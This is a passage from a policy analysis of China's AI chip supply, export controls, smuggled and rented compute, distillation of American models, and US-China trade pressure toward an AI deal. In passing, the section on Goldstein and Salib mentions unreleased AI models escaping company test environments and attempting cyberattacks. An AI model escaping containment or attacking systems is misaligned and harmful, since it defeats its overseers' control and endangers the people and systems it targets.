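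If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggled HBM would raise that share, but Epoch AI estimates that even smuggling ten times the domestic supply, which would cost more than $40 billion, would raise it to only 11 percent. Epoch AI's estimate of current smuggling is speculative, because it relies on unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue.

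CXMT's planned growth would ease the memory shortage. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, but Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Huawei's weak processors would by then be the greater handicap. Huawei plans to double their performance with each of the next two generations, mostly by putting more silicon into each package. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, reports that Huawei has moved the next generation, the Ascend 960DT, up to early 2027. From 2030, Huawei also plans to stack one layer of logic on another, which would fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography.

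### Chinese lithography machines

China began producing its own immersion DUV machines in 2026, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li 2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James 2026) puts Chinese production at five machines a year, compared with 130 at ASML. SMIC is testing a Chinese machine that the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng helped develop, but its lenses come from the German company Zeiss, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc 2026), which relays *Financial Times* reporting. Zeiss says it sells lithography lenses only to ASML. Unless Chinese companies learn to make such lenses, the machine will depend on a foreign supply that could be cut off.

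An EUV machine is much further off. In October 2026 a Chinese startup, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source and promised to commercialize it in three to five years. ASML's newest production machines use about 500 watts, and at 15 watts the same exposure would take more than 30 times as long. A complete machine also needs extremely smooth mirrors and a stage that moves the wafer very precisely. China has a prototype that has made no chips. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) reports that experts doubt China can build a commercially useful machine within ten years. The two she quotes are South Korean professors who know the field well but have no more access to secret Chinese projects than other outsiders do.

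### Did the controls speed up self-reliance?

ASML argues that cutting China off would only make Chinese toolmakers advance faster, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). ASML has an obvious interest in saying this, since about a fifth of its sales this year are in China. But the argument does not depend on ASML's motives, because export controls guarantee customers for Chinese toolmakers, much as earlier embargoes did for Indian and South African producers.

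Huawei's recovery is the best-known evidence for this view. The company's revenue reached 862 billion yuan in 2024, close to its record of 891 billion in 2020. It now finances Chinese lithography suppliers and helps get their machines into factories. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein whom Stanciuc quotes, says the effort needed "a central orchestrating power" to coordinate thousands of suppliers and customers. Huawei had little reason to take on that role while it could buy from TSMC.

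SMIC has benefited too. Its profit nearly tripled in the second quarter of 2026, with its factories running at 94 percent of capacity (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). In the third quarter, it made 91 percent of its sales in China (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). The profits are weaker evidence of this benefit than they look, because a worldwide boom in demand for AI chips would have helped SMIC even without the controls.

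Defenders of the controls answer that China wanted self-reliance long before 2019. The government set up a national chip fund with about 139 billion yuan in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, released the following year, aimed to meet most of the country's demand for chips with domestic production. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. On this view, relaxing them would give China better technology now without persuading its government to give up on self-reliance.

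China's plans to build up its chip industry predated the export controls but had achieved little. Factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, supplied 12.7 percent of the country's chip market in 2011 and 16.7 percent in 2021, according to the research firm IC Insights. The government had provided money and set targets, but Chinese phone and computer makers still preferred foreign chips. Funding also grew after the controls began, with a second national fund raising about 204 billion yuan in 2019 and a third raising 344 billion in 2024.

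The controls therefore probably made China replace foreign suppliers sooner, but they also left it with worse chips than it would otherwise have had. Liang's letter is good evidence of the harm to quality, since it came from inside SMIC and concerned a specific machine that ASML had been ready to sell. With EUV, SMIC might have reached 5 nanometers in the early 2020s. Both sides can claim to be right because one is talking about where China's chips come from and the other about how good they are.

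### What company-level studies found

The most careful study of switching after the controls, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), looks mainly at American sellers. This Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, by Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva, matches the Chinese companies under American export controls to a commercial database of suppliers and customers. It then compares American suppliers, when the United States restricted one of their Chinese customers, with other American companies over the same period.

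The affected suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including customers that the controls did not cover. Crosignani and his coauthors found no sign that the suppliers replaced these customers with buyers in the United States or allied countries. The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 percent relative to what overall market movements would predict, which cost them an average of $857 million each in market value and about $130 billion in total. Their profits and employment also fell.

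This explains why American companies lobby against export controls, and it shows that restricting sales to one buyer pushes other buyers away. It is less informative about how well the Chinese buyers coped, because the data record a broken contract the same way whether the customer found a better supplier, a worse one or none.

Product teardowns give some evidence of how much Chinese companies have switched to domestic parts. In 2023 the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* and Fomalhaut Techno Solutions, a Tokyo company that dismantles electronics, identified and priced the parts in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro. Chinese parts made up 47 percent of the total value, compared with 29 percent in a similar Huawei phone from 2020. The largest change was the screen, which came from the Chinese company BOE instead of South Korea's LG. BOE was already one of the world's largest screen makers, so this switch was much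 easier than replacing TSMC. Comparing two phones from one company also cannot show how much of the change would have happened without export controls.

The evidence lacks a study that follows many Chinese factories over time and compares tools that became restricted with similar tools that did not. The case that controls sped up self-reliance would be much stronger if Chinese toolmakers gained market share faster in the restricted tools.

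### Denial for five or ten years

The record better supports the claim that export controls can deny China advanced chips for five years than for ten. Epoch AI expects Huawei's processors to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, and SMIC is unlikely to have Chinese EUV machines by then. Stacked logic or a working EUV machine could narrow the gap in the 2030s, though forecasts that far ahead are little more than informed guesses. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that controls can at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts.

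For an AI regime, however, the test is whether export controls can keep China's training runs under MIRI's ceiling, the same test applied to Russia's chips. Using only Chinese memory, Huawei could make processors in 2028 with the combined computing power of almost a million H100s. A tenth of those processors, running at 40 percent of their peak speed, could perform 10²⁶ operations in a month, a hundred times the ceiling. If Huawei's poor software halved that speed, the run would take two months. Even an embargo that kept Huawei at 1 percent of Nvidia's output would not keep China under the ceiling.

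If China were the defector, the coalition would therefore have to shut down much of China's existing chip production as well as block new tools. The obvious way is to stop servicing the foreign machines in Chinese factories, as the MATCH Act proposes. Nobody knows how quickly output would fall. The memory maker YMTC lost its American service engineers in October 2022 and was still releasing more advanced chips in 2025, though it could still turn to Japanese and European suppliers. A coalition that included all the toolmaking countries could do more damage, but it would have to start before Chinese toolmakers could supply spare parts.

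To prevent stockpiling, the coalition would also need to act faster than the United States and its allies have. The foreign memory that Chinese companies bought before the 2024 rule lasted them about two years. If members agreed on the list in secret and enforced it on the same day, a defector would have only what it already held. MIRI's draft names the goods it would restrict, so a government planning to leave could start buying them years in advance.

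Smaller states have no chipmakers like SMIC or CXMT, so denying them AI chips should work for much longer unless China supplies them. For now, Chinese developers want more AI chips than Chinese factories can make, so few are likely to be left for export. That could change by 2030, when Huawei's output would equal 12 to 18 million H100s in Epoch AI's optimistic case. One percent of that output would give a state outside the regime the equivalent of at least 120,000 H100s, more than thirteen times as many as the servers shipped from India to Russia could have held.

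## China's AI models and their supply of computing power

Huawei's best processors trail Nvidia's by years, but the best Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by months. Chinese developers have stayed that close mainly by using American chips, some sold legally, some smuggled and some rented abroad. They have also trained their models on the outputs of American ones.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

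In mid-2022, a few months before the United States first restricted exports of AI chips to China, researchers at Tsinghua University trained the model GLM-130B on 768 Nvidia A100 chips. They reported that it did better than GPT-3, which OpenAI had described two years earlier, so by that comparison China was about two years behind the United States.

The most useful measure since then is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, or benchmarks, into one number. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark will be about

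1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI estimates all these values together, so it can compare models with no benchmarks in common. It fixes the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150.

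Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The longest lag probably followed OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The 2025 scores below are Epoch AI's. The 2026 scores come from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026). The score for Kimi K3 is a preliminary estimate.

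| | Best Chinese model | Score | Best public American model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba) | 145 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 147 |
| December 2025 | Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 145 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 154 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 156 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 160 |

Most of these scores could be off by about three points, so the two countries were almost level in July 2025. Five months later, China's best score was still the same, and OpenAI's o3 had passed it in April. The lag shrinks when a strong Chinese model comes out and grows until the next one, so the lag on a single date can be misleading.

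The lag in months has also fallen faster than the difference in ability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models (those anyone can download), most of them Chinese, have trailed by four months and 8 points on average, according to Epoch AI. In December 2025 the difference was about 9 points, which then amounted to a lag of eight months. American models now improve faster, so each month of lag means a larger difference in ability.

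The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar method but includes private tests. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5, released eight months earlier (CAISI (2026)). DeepSeek's own results had suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI's figure is more believable because developers cannot tune a model to tests they have never seen, and CAISI chose its benchmarks before it knew the results. CAISI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving.

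The Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The model had "all but erased" the American lead, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). On a popular index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 was only about six weeks behind. scaling01 notes that 58 percent of that index comes from agent tasks and short coding problems, and puts the lag on Epoch AI's broader index at 4.4 to 5.3 months. Kimi K3 also did much worse than recent American models at cyberattack tasks, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

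All these figures compare released models, so they probably understate the lag. In February 2026, nearly five months before Kimi K3 came out, Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview, which scores about 161.

### Chips that Nvidia could sell legally

The October 2022 rules blocked sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China, so Nvidia designed weaker versions that stayed under the limits. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, one of these weaker versions. The United States blocked the H800 in October 2023, and Nvidia replaced it with the H20. The H20 is slow at calculation but has fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them.

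In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China by requiring a license. In August it let Nvidia resume them in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December it approved sales of the H200 for a 25 percent share, and in January 2026 it began deciding on such sales case by case instead of generally presuming against them (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). The H200 is nearly six times as powerful as the H20, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025).

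Bauerle Danzman asks why Dutch or Japanese companies should keep giving up Chinese customers while Washington takes a share of Nvidia's sales there. A coalition would face the same question if one member sold exemptions to its own companies.

The Chinese government also kept chips out. According to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026), by November 2026 it was withholding approval for about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips to enter from Hong Kong because it wanted companies to use Chinese processors. Those chips could do about two-thirds as much computing as all the chips Huawei is expected to make this year. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, although it holds some export licenses.

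### Smuggled and rented chips

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That is enough electricity for about a million H100s. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) describes trade records that are part of the firm's evidence. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so the difference shows that most of the servers travel through other countries.

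The category also covers ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, but the machines arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost around $400,000 each on average, a price that fits AI servers and little else. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At that price, this would amount to about 27,500 servers with 220,000 processors, roughly a quarter of the firm's total. The rest of that total depends on private data and on shipments from other years, so the evidence firmly establishes large-scale smuggling but not the 1.5 gigawatts.

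A Chinese company could not import an H100, but it could legally pay a data center in Malaysia to run its training job on thousands of them. The success of Kimi K3 drew Washington's attention to this gap, and *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency was mapping the rentals by August 2026. Kok and colleagues cite an estimate that overseas data centers supply about 30 percent of the computing power available to Chinese companies. They also cite the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which put the rented total at the equivalent of about a million H100s at the end of 2026. The two estimates imply that Chinese companies have a little over three million H100 equivalents in all.

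### Models trained on Chinese chips

Chinese chips can train large models. Meituan, best known for food delivery, trained its LongCat 2.0 model wholly on Chinese hardware. In April 2025 Huawei described Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters that it trained on 8,192 of its own Ascend processors, using 13.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the run needed

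6 × (1.35 × 10¹¹) × (1.32 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁵ operations

This is ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft.

Many Ascends, though described as Chinese hardware, contain dies that TSMC made in Taiwan or memory that Huawei stockpiled from foreign suppliers. Models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have led the Chinese rankings on Epoch AI's index, but LongCat and Pangu never have. DeepSeek tried to train on Ascends and failed. James Chai, a researcher in Singapore, told the Associated Press that Chinese AI companies are "still heavily dependent" on Nvidia's best chips (ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026)).

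### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the original method, the student sees how likely the teacher thinks each possible next token is. Training then adjusts the student to minimize

−Σ *p*(*x*) log *q*(*x*)

where *p*(*x*) is the teacher's probability for the token *x* and *q*(*x*) is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. American companies usually sell only the finished text, so an outsider trains the student to imitate that text, or asks the teacher to grade the student's answers.

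In January 2025, DeepSeek measured the benefit by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800,000 examples, most of them written by DeepSeek's own, much larger R1. The resulting model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a difficult American high-school mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model at length by trial and error, it solved 47 percent.

This kind of training also takes little computing power. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them twice, training the student took about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations. MIRI's draft allows more than fifty times as much for further training of an existing model.

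Chip controls cannot stop distillation because the teacher model runs on chips in American data centers and the student model's developer needs only the teacher's answers. The American AI companies have to stop it themselves by refusing suspicious customers. In February 2026 Anthropic said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic wants the government to disrupt distillation and tighten chip controls, and it has an interest in both because it competes with these companies.

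Analysts disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that China's steady lag of a few months looks like the time it takes to copy each American model. But followers would also trail steadily if they were reading published research and hiring good engineers. scaling01 adds that catching up is easier than leading because the leader has already shown what works. Distillation probably explains part of China's progress, but nobody outside the Chinese companies can say how much.

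A defector could use distillation to approach the coalition's best models, but distillation would help much less in surpassing them. The coalition would therefore have to control who can use its models as well as who can buy its chips.

### The restrictions of November 2026

The American rule that took effect on November 19 closes off most of Chinese companies' access to rented computing power. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere if it knows the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American companies. Morrison Foerster explains that data centers already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027,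 to get a license.

The rule sets the threshold at 12 million points of "total processing performance", a score based on a chip's speed and the size of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a Chinese company can still rent up to about 760 of them in one data center or a group of linked ones. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, those chips could reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in less than six weeks. The threshold is reasonable for slowing companies that want to train models a hundred times larger, but far too high for a regime that bans runs above that ceiling. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can also still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

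On November 23 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six other Southeast Asian organizations to the Entity List. The department had been investigating whether Megaspeed supplied American computing power to Chinese customers. According to reports cited in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the department stalled the listing for months after Nvidia's general counsel contacted it, and acted only after a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive.

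Chinese companies said within days of the rule that it would hurt them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its plans for data centers. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center that would serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The companies' statements are fairly good evidence, since a listed company gains little by telling shareholders that its products will be late. But the companies made them before they knew how many licenses Washington would grant.

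Startups will probably suffer most. An analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues expects Moonshot and MiniMax to have to rent computing power from larger Chinese rivals that own data centers. Even DeepSeek is waiting more than a year for the newest Chinese chips. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a headline forecast that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months, which would be within the range of their lag over the past three years.

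### Rhodium Group's scenarios

On December 2 the Rhodium Group published two scenarios for the American lead over China in computing power. Rhodium compares all the computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese companies can use, wherever it is.

In the permissive scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the United States enforces its limits on chip rental and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses.

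| | US lead in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement doubles the lead in 2027, from sixfold to twelvefold. By 2030, though, the lead depends just as much on how fast Chinese factories increase production. It is fivefold under strict controls with fast Chinese growth, the same as under permissive controls with slow growth. Strict enforcement could also make fast growth more likely by sending more customers to Huawei, though Chinese factories would still be short of machines and memory.

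Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between the two scenarios is most likely, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation. It also argues that both policies require the United States to first stop chip smuggling and unregulated chip rental. A deal to sell access through American cloud companies is worth little if Chinese customers can get the same chips elsewhere.

A lead in computing power turns into a much smaller lead in time. If one side has *G* times as much computing power, and the computing power behind frontier models grows *g* times a year (counting better methods as well as more chips), the other side is behind by

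log *G* / log *g* years

If *g* is 10, a sixfold lead in computing power amounts to about nine months, a twelvefold lead to 13 months and a seventeenfold lead to 15 months. Doubling the lead adds less than four months. The formula is crude because it leaves out distillation and because national totals include chips used to answer users' questions. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B came within five points of GPT-5 with perhaps 7 percent of the training computation, although the figure for GPT-5 is very uncertain.

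### A delay that moves with the frontier

Chinese developers have reached each American level of capability some months later, though the delay has varied widely. It was shorter in July 2026 than in 2023, even though the United States had tightened several of its export controls in between. This is weak evidence that the controls have no effect, because Chinese companies could still get American chips by at least one route throughout. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The controls have probably kept Chinese models from catching up completely, but nobody knows how many months of the lag they account for, because China was already behind when the controls began.

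A delay of a few months could matter a great deal to the leading country if AI systems soon begin to design their own successors without human help. Rhodium Group describes a dispute about this. Anthropic and others who favor tight controls think the first country to build such systems might gain a decisive lead. They also argue that the United States can safely slow its own AI development only if it slows China's too. Huang and his allies expect more gradual progress and would rather keep China dependent on American chips. An international regime would need a much longer delay, because its members would stop at a limit that Chinese models had passed by the end of 2023.

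According to Bauerle Danzman, the Biden administration wanted as large a lead as possible over China. It did not offer to lift the export controls if Chinese companies limited their models. The Trump administration offered access to better chips, but in return for a share of Nvidia's revenue. China therefore had nothing to gain from restraint, so its refusal to slow down is weak evidence of how it would respond to an offer of relief in return for limits.

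Access to computing power is the coalition's most obvious inducement, but the Chinese government has been turning some of it away, including the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. It did so even while Chinese companies were short of chips, because it did not want to depend on an American supplier. An offer to China may therefore have to address that concern as well as provide chips.

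## Trade pressure and retaliation between the United States and China

China can turn away Nvidia's chips more easily than it could give up its goods exports to the United States, which were worth $439 billion in 2024. The United States could therefore try to push China into an AI agreement by threatening its trade as a whole. In 2025 President Trump made threats on that scale over ordinary trade disputes. China retaliated by restricting exports of magnets that car factories need, and by the end of October the two governments had agreed to suspend many of their measures against each other.

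### The 2025 tariffs and the magnet shortage

Trump put an extra 10 percent tariff on Chinese goods in February 2025 and doubled it in March, citing China's part in the fentanyl trade. On April 2 he announced another 34 percent, along with new tariffs on nearly every other country. China matched the 34 percent, and each government then raised its rates in response to the other. By April 12 the new American tariffs were 145 percent and the Chinese ones 125 percent, high enough to make most of the trade unprofitable.

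According to *How Xi Played Trump* in Foreign Affairs, China usually responded mildly to American tariffs and export controls until late 2024. On April 4, 2025, it went beyond matching American tariffs and began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Some of these metals keep magnets strong at high temperatures, so motors in cars, missiles and factory machines depend on them. China mines roughly 70 percent of the world's supply of rare earths and refines around 90 percent.

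China issued the licenses slowly, and it exported 74 percent fewer magnets in May than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago plant for about a week, Suzuki stopped making one of its cars in Japan, and several European parts makers shut production lines.

On May 12 the United States cut its new tariffs to 30 percent and China cut its own to 10 percent, both for 90 days, but magnets remained scarce. The United States responded by restricting sales of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane to China. After talks in London in June, it withdrew those restrictions and China issued more export licenses for magnets. American factories received over seven times as many magnets in June as in May. In July the Trump administration said Nvidia could again sell its H20 chip to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described this as part of the magnet deal, which meant that the United States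 had used some of its influence over Chinese AI to get magnets.

A second confrontation began in the autumn. At the end of September the United States extended its Entity List to subsidiaries of companies already on it. On October 9 China added five more rare earths to its export controls. It also claimed authority over foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value, and planned case-by-case reviews for buyers that made advanced chips. The United States had used a similar claim over foreign-made goods to cut Huawei off from TSMC. Trump threatened a further 100 percent tariff from November 1.

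Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on October 30 and agreed to a truce. The United States halved its fentanyl tariff and suspended the subsidiary rule for a year. China suspended its October controls for a year but kept the April licensing rules. It also agreed to act against fentanyl ingredients and resumed buying American soybeans, which it had been boycotting.

### What each side could do to the other

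The US Census Bureau's figures for trade in goods make China look like the weaker side.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US imports from China | $439 billion | $308 billion |
| US exports to China | $143 billion | $106 billion |

In 2024, China's exports to the United States equalled about 2.3 percent of its economic output, while American exports to China equalled 0.5 percent of American output. China's exports to the United States fell by $130 billion in 2025, about 0.7 percent of its output, but its total exports still grew by more than 5 percent because it sold more to other countries. Some of the goods sold to those countries probably still reached American buyers.

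Trade totals also poorly predict the effects of a cutoff. *How scared should you be of "the China squeeze"?* (2025) argues that China's power comes from its exports rather than its imports. In 2024 the United States imported about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals, not counting finished magnets, equal to less than 0.05% of its imports from China. But if a $40,000 car needs $100 of magnets, withholding $1 million of magnets can stop production of $400 million of cars. The real ratio would be lower because factories hold stocks and can redesign some parts, though few can redesign them within weeks.

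China's advantage in magnets will probably shrink. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. As in India and South Africa, an embargo had led the government to fund a domestic industry. But MP's large new magnet factory is not due to start until 2028.

The truce has lasted, though each side is holding something back. Trump and Xi extended it until January 10, 2027, and agreed on a framework for reducing tariffs on $30 billion of goods (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). China is on track to buy the soybeans it promised for 2026, but it has bought only a fraction of the other farm goods, and its rare-earth shipments are still far below their earlier level (AsiaOne, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his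 hand*, 2026). Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat quoted in the AsiaOne article, says China has learned to keep its promises "step by step". This lets China withhold the remaining concessions if Washington takes a harder line.

Trump's tariff threats now take longer to carry out than before. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law he had used to impose tariffs in 2025 does not authorize them. In July he imposed a 12.5 percent tariff on Chinese goods under a different law, which requires an investigation first.

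Fear of losing the truce has also restrained Washington. The administration held back new export controls and sanctions in response to Chinese cyberespionage, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026). Alan Estevez, who ran export controls under President Biden, predicted in Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race With Relaxed US Controls* (2026) that the deal would prevent any significant change in 2026. His prediction held for ten months, but in November the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips, and the rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China can therefore make new controls less likely, but it cannot count on stopping them.

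### A threat to make China slow down

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib propose using this kind of pressure for AI. They argue that China will not agree to slow down on terms that leave it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring about a deal that binds both countries. They wrote after several leaders of AI companies had called for slower development and unreleased models had escaped from the companies' test environments and attempted cyberattacks.

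A small example shows how such a threat could work. Suppose China's leaders value the four possible outcomes like this, on an arbitrary scale.

| | The US slows | The US races |
|---|---|---|
| China slows | 3 | 0 |
| China races | 3 | 2 |

For China, a mutual slowdown scores no higher than racing ahead alone because it would keep China in second place. If *p* is the chance that the United States slows down, slowing is worth 3*p* to China and racing is worth 2 + *p*. Racing is better whenever *p* is below 1, so no believable American promise would be enough to make China slow down. If the United States would impose a 1-point penalty if and only if China raced, the value of racing would fall to 1 + *p*, and China would do better by slowing whenever *p* was above one-half.

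Better terms would also help. If the deal gave China a fair chance to catch up, so that a mutual slowdown was worth 4, China would slow down without a threat once *p* passed two-thirds. With better terms and the threat, a *p* of one-third would be enough. But a threat can lower *p* by convincing China's leaders that the United States only wants to hold them back. And if they expect the penalty whether or not they slow down, it won't affect their choice.

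*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a theoretical study of a pause between the two countries, assumes that mutual restraint would benefit both but finds that racing can persist anyway. An agreement holds only while each country still has time to respond if the other makes a secret advance. A trade threat might get China to sign, but it cannot provide that time. Inspections and spare computing power would have to keep either country from gaining a decisive lead before the other noticed.

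The events of 2025 weaken the case for threatening trade in general. Trump imposed the largest tariffs in modern American history and cut most of them about a month later, after China had restricted magnet exports and American importers had begun cancelling orders. Under this pressure, China agreed to buy soybeans, to police chemicals and to suspend controls it had introduced during the dispute. These concessions were small compared with a slowdown in AI. A Chinese government that remembers this would expect another general cutoff to be short, which reduces *t*, the number of years the sanctions last, in the inequality for deterrence.

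Restricting only chips and computing power would cost American shoppers much less, and it would directly reduce *s*, the chance that China's frontier projects succeed. But China could still retaliate by restricting other goods. It answered tariffs with controls on magnets in April, and it answered a rule about blacklisted companies with broader controls in October. The United States would need a stockpile of magnets, or its own magnet factories, before it could safely impose these restrictions.

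The comparison with 2025 is unfair to Goldstein and Salib in two ways. Trump offered little in return for his demands, which changed often, whereas an AI deal would require the United States to slow down as well. He was also putting tariffs on American allies. The European Union buys more from China than the United States does, so a joint threat from both would put more than twice as much Chinese trade at risk. But China would also have more governments to retaliate against, and some might give in early.

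The larger obstacle is in Washington, because a threat meant to secure a mutual slowdown is believable only if the president wants one. Trump has written, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*), and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that the United States cannot pause. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the two governments start with talks to define the most urgent dangers and share safety research. Such talks would require much less of both governments than a slowdown, but they might make a later American promise to slow down easier to believe.

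### Withholding chips or selling them

Dario Amodei wants to slow AI development without giving up the American lead. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposes outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as compliance can be verified. It also calls on Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, again calls for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and the controls are meant to keep China behind while American companies take more care.

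Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, persuaded Trump to allow H20 chip sales to China again in 2025 by arguing that the United States is better off if China depends on American-designed chips, Phenomenal World (2025) reports. On this view, China has something to lose as long as it relies on American chips, but cutting it off gives it a strong reason to replace them permanently. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* also describes conditional sales as a way to keep some influence. Nvidia would profit if policymakers accepted this argument.

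Offering to lift a cutoff can put as much at stake as threatening to impose one. Suppose American chips are worth $50 billion a year more to Chinese companies than the Chinese chips they would otherwise use. The United States can threaten to take away that $50 billion a year if it is selling the chips, or offer to restore it if it is withholding them.

While chip sales continue, Chinese developers train larger models and build up a stock of chips that will outlast any cutoff. If a fifth of their chips wear out each year, four-fifths will still work a year after deliveries stop. If the United States withholds chips, the developers have less computing power, but Huawei gets their orders, and the $50 billion shrinks as Huawei's chips improve. Selling therefore suits a government that expects to make its demand soon and can wait for the cutoff to hurt, while denial suits one that mainly wants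 to limit what China can build and does not expect to bargain.

Each policy also depends on a commitment that China has reason to doubt. A threat to stop sales works only if China thinks Washington would give up the revenue and accept retaliation, and an offer to resume sales works only if China thinks they would continue. In 2025 the United States stopped H20 sales and restored them within four months. The US licensing office may also be unable to deliver relief reliably. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) found tens of thousands of license applications stuck there after specialists left.

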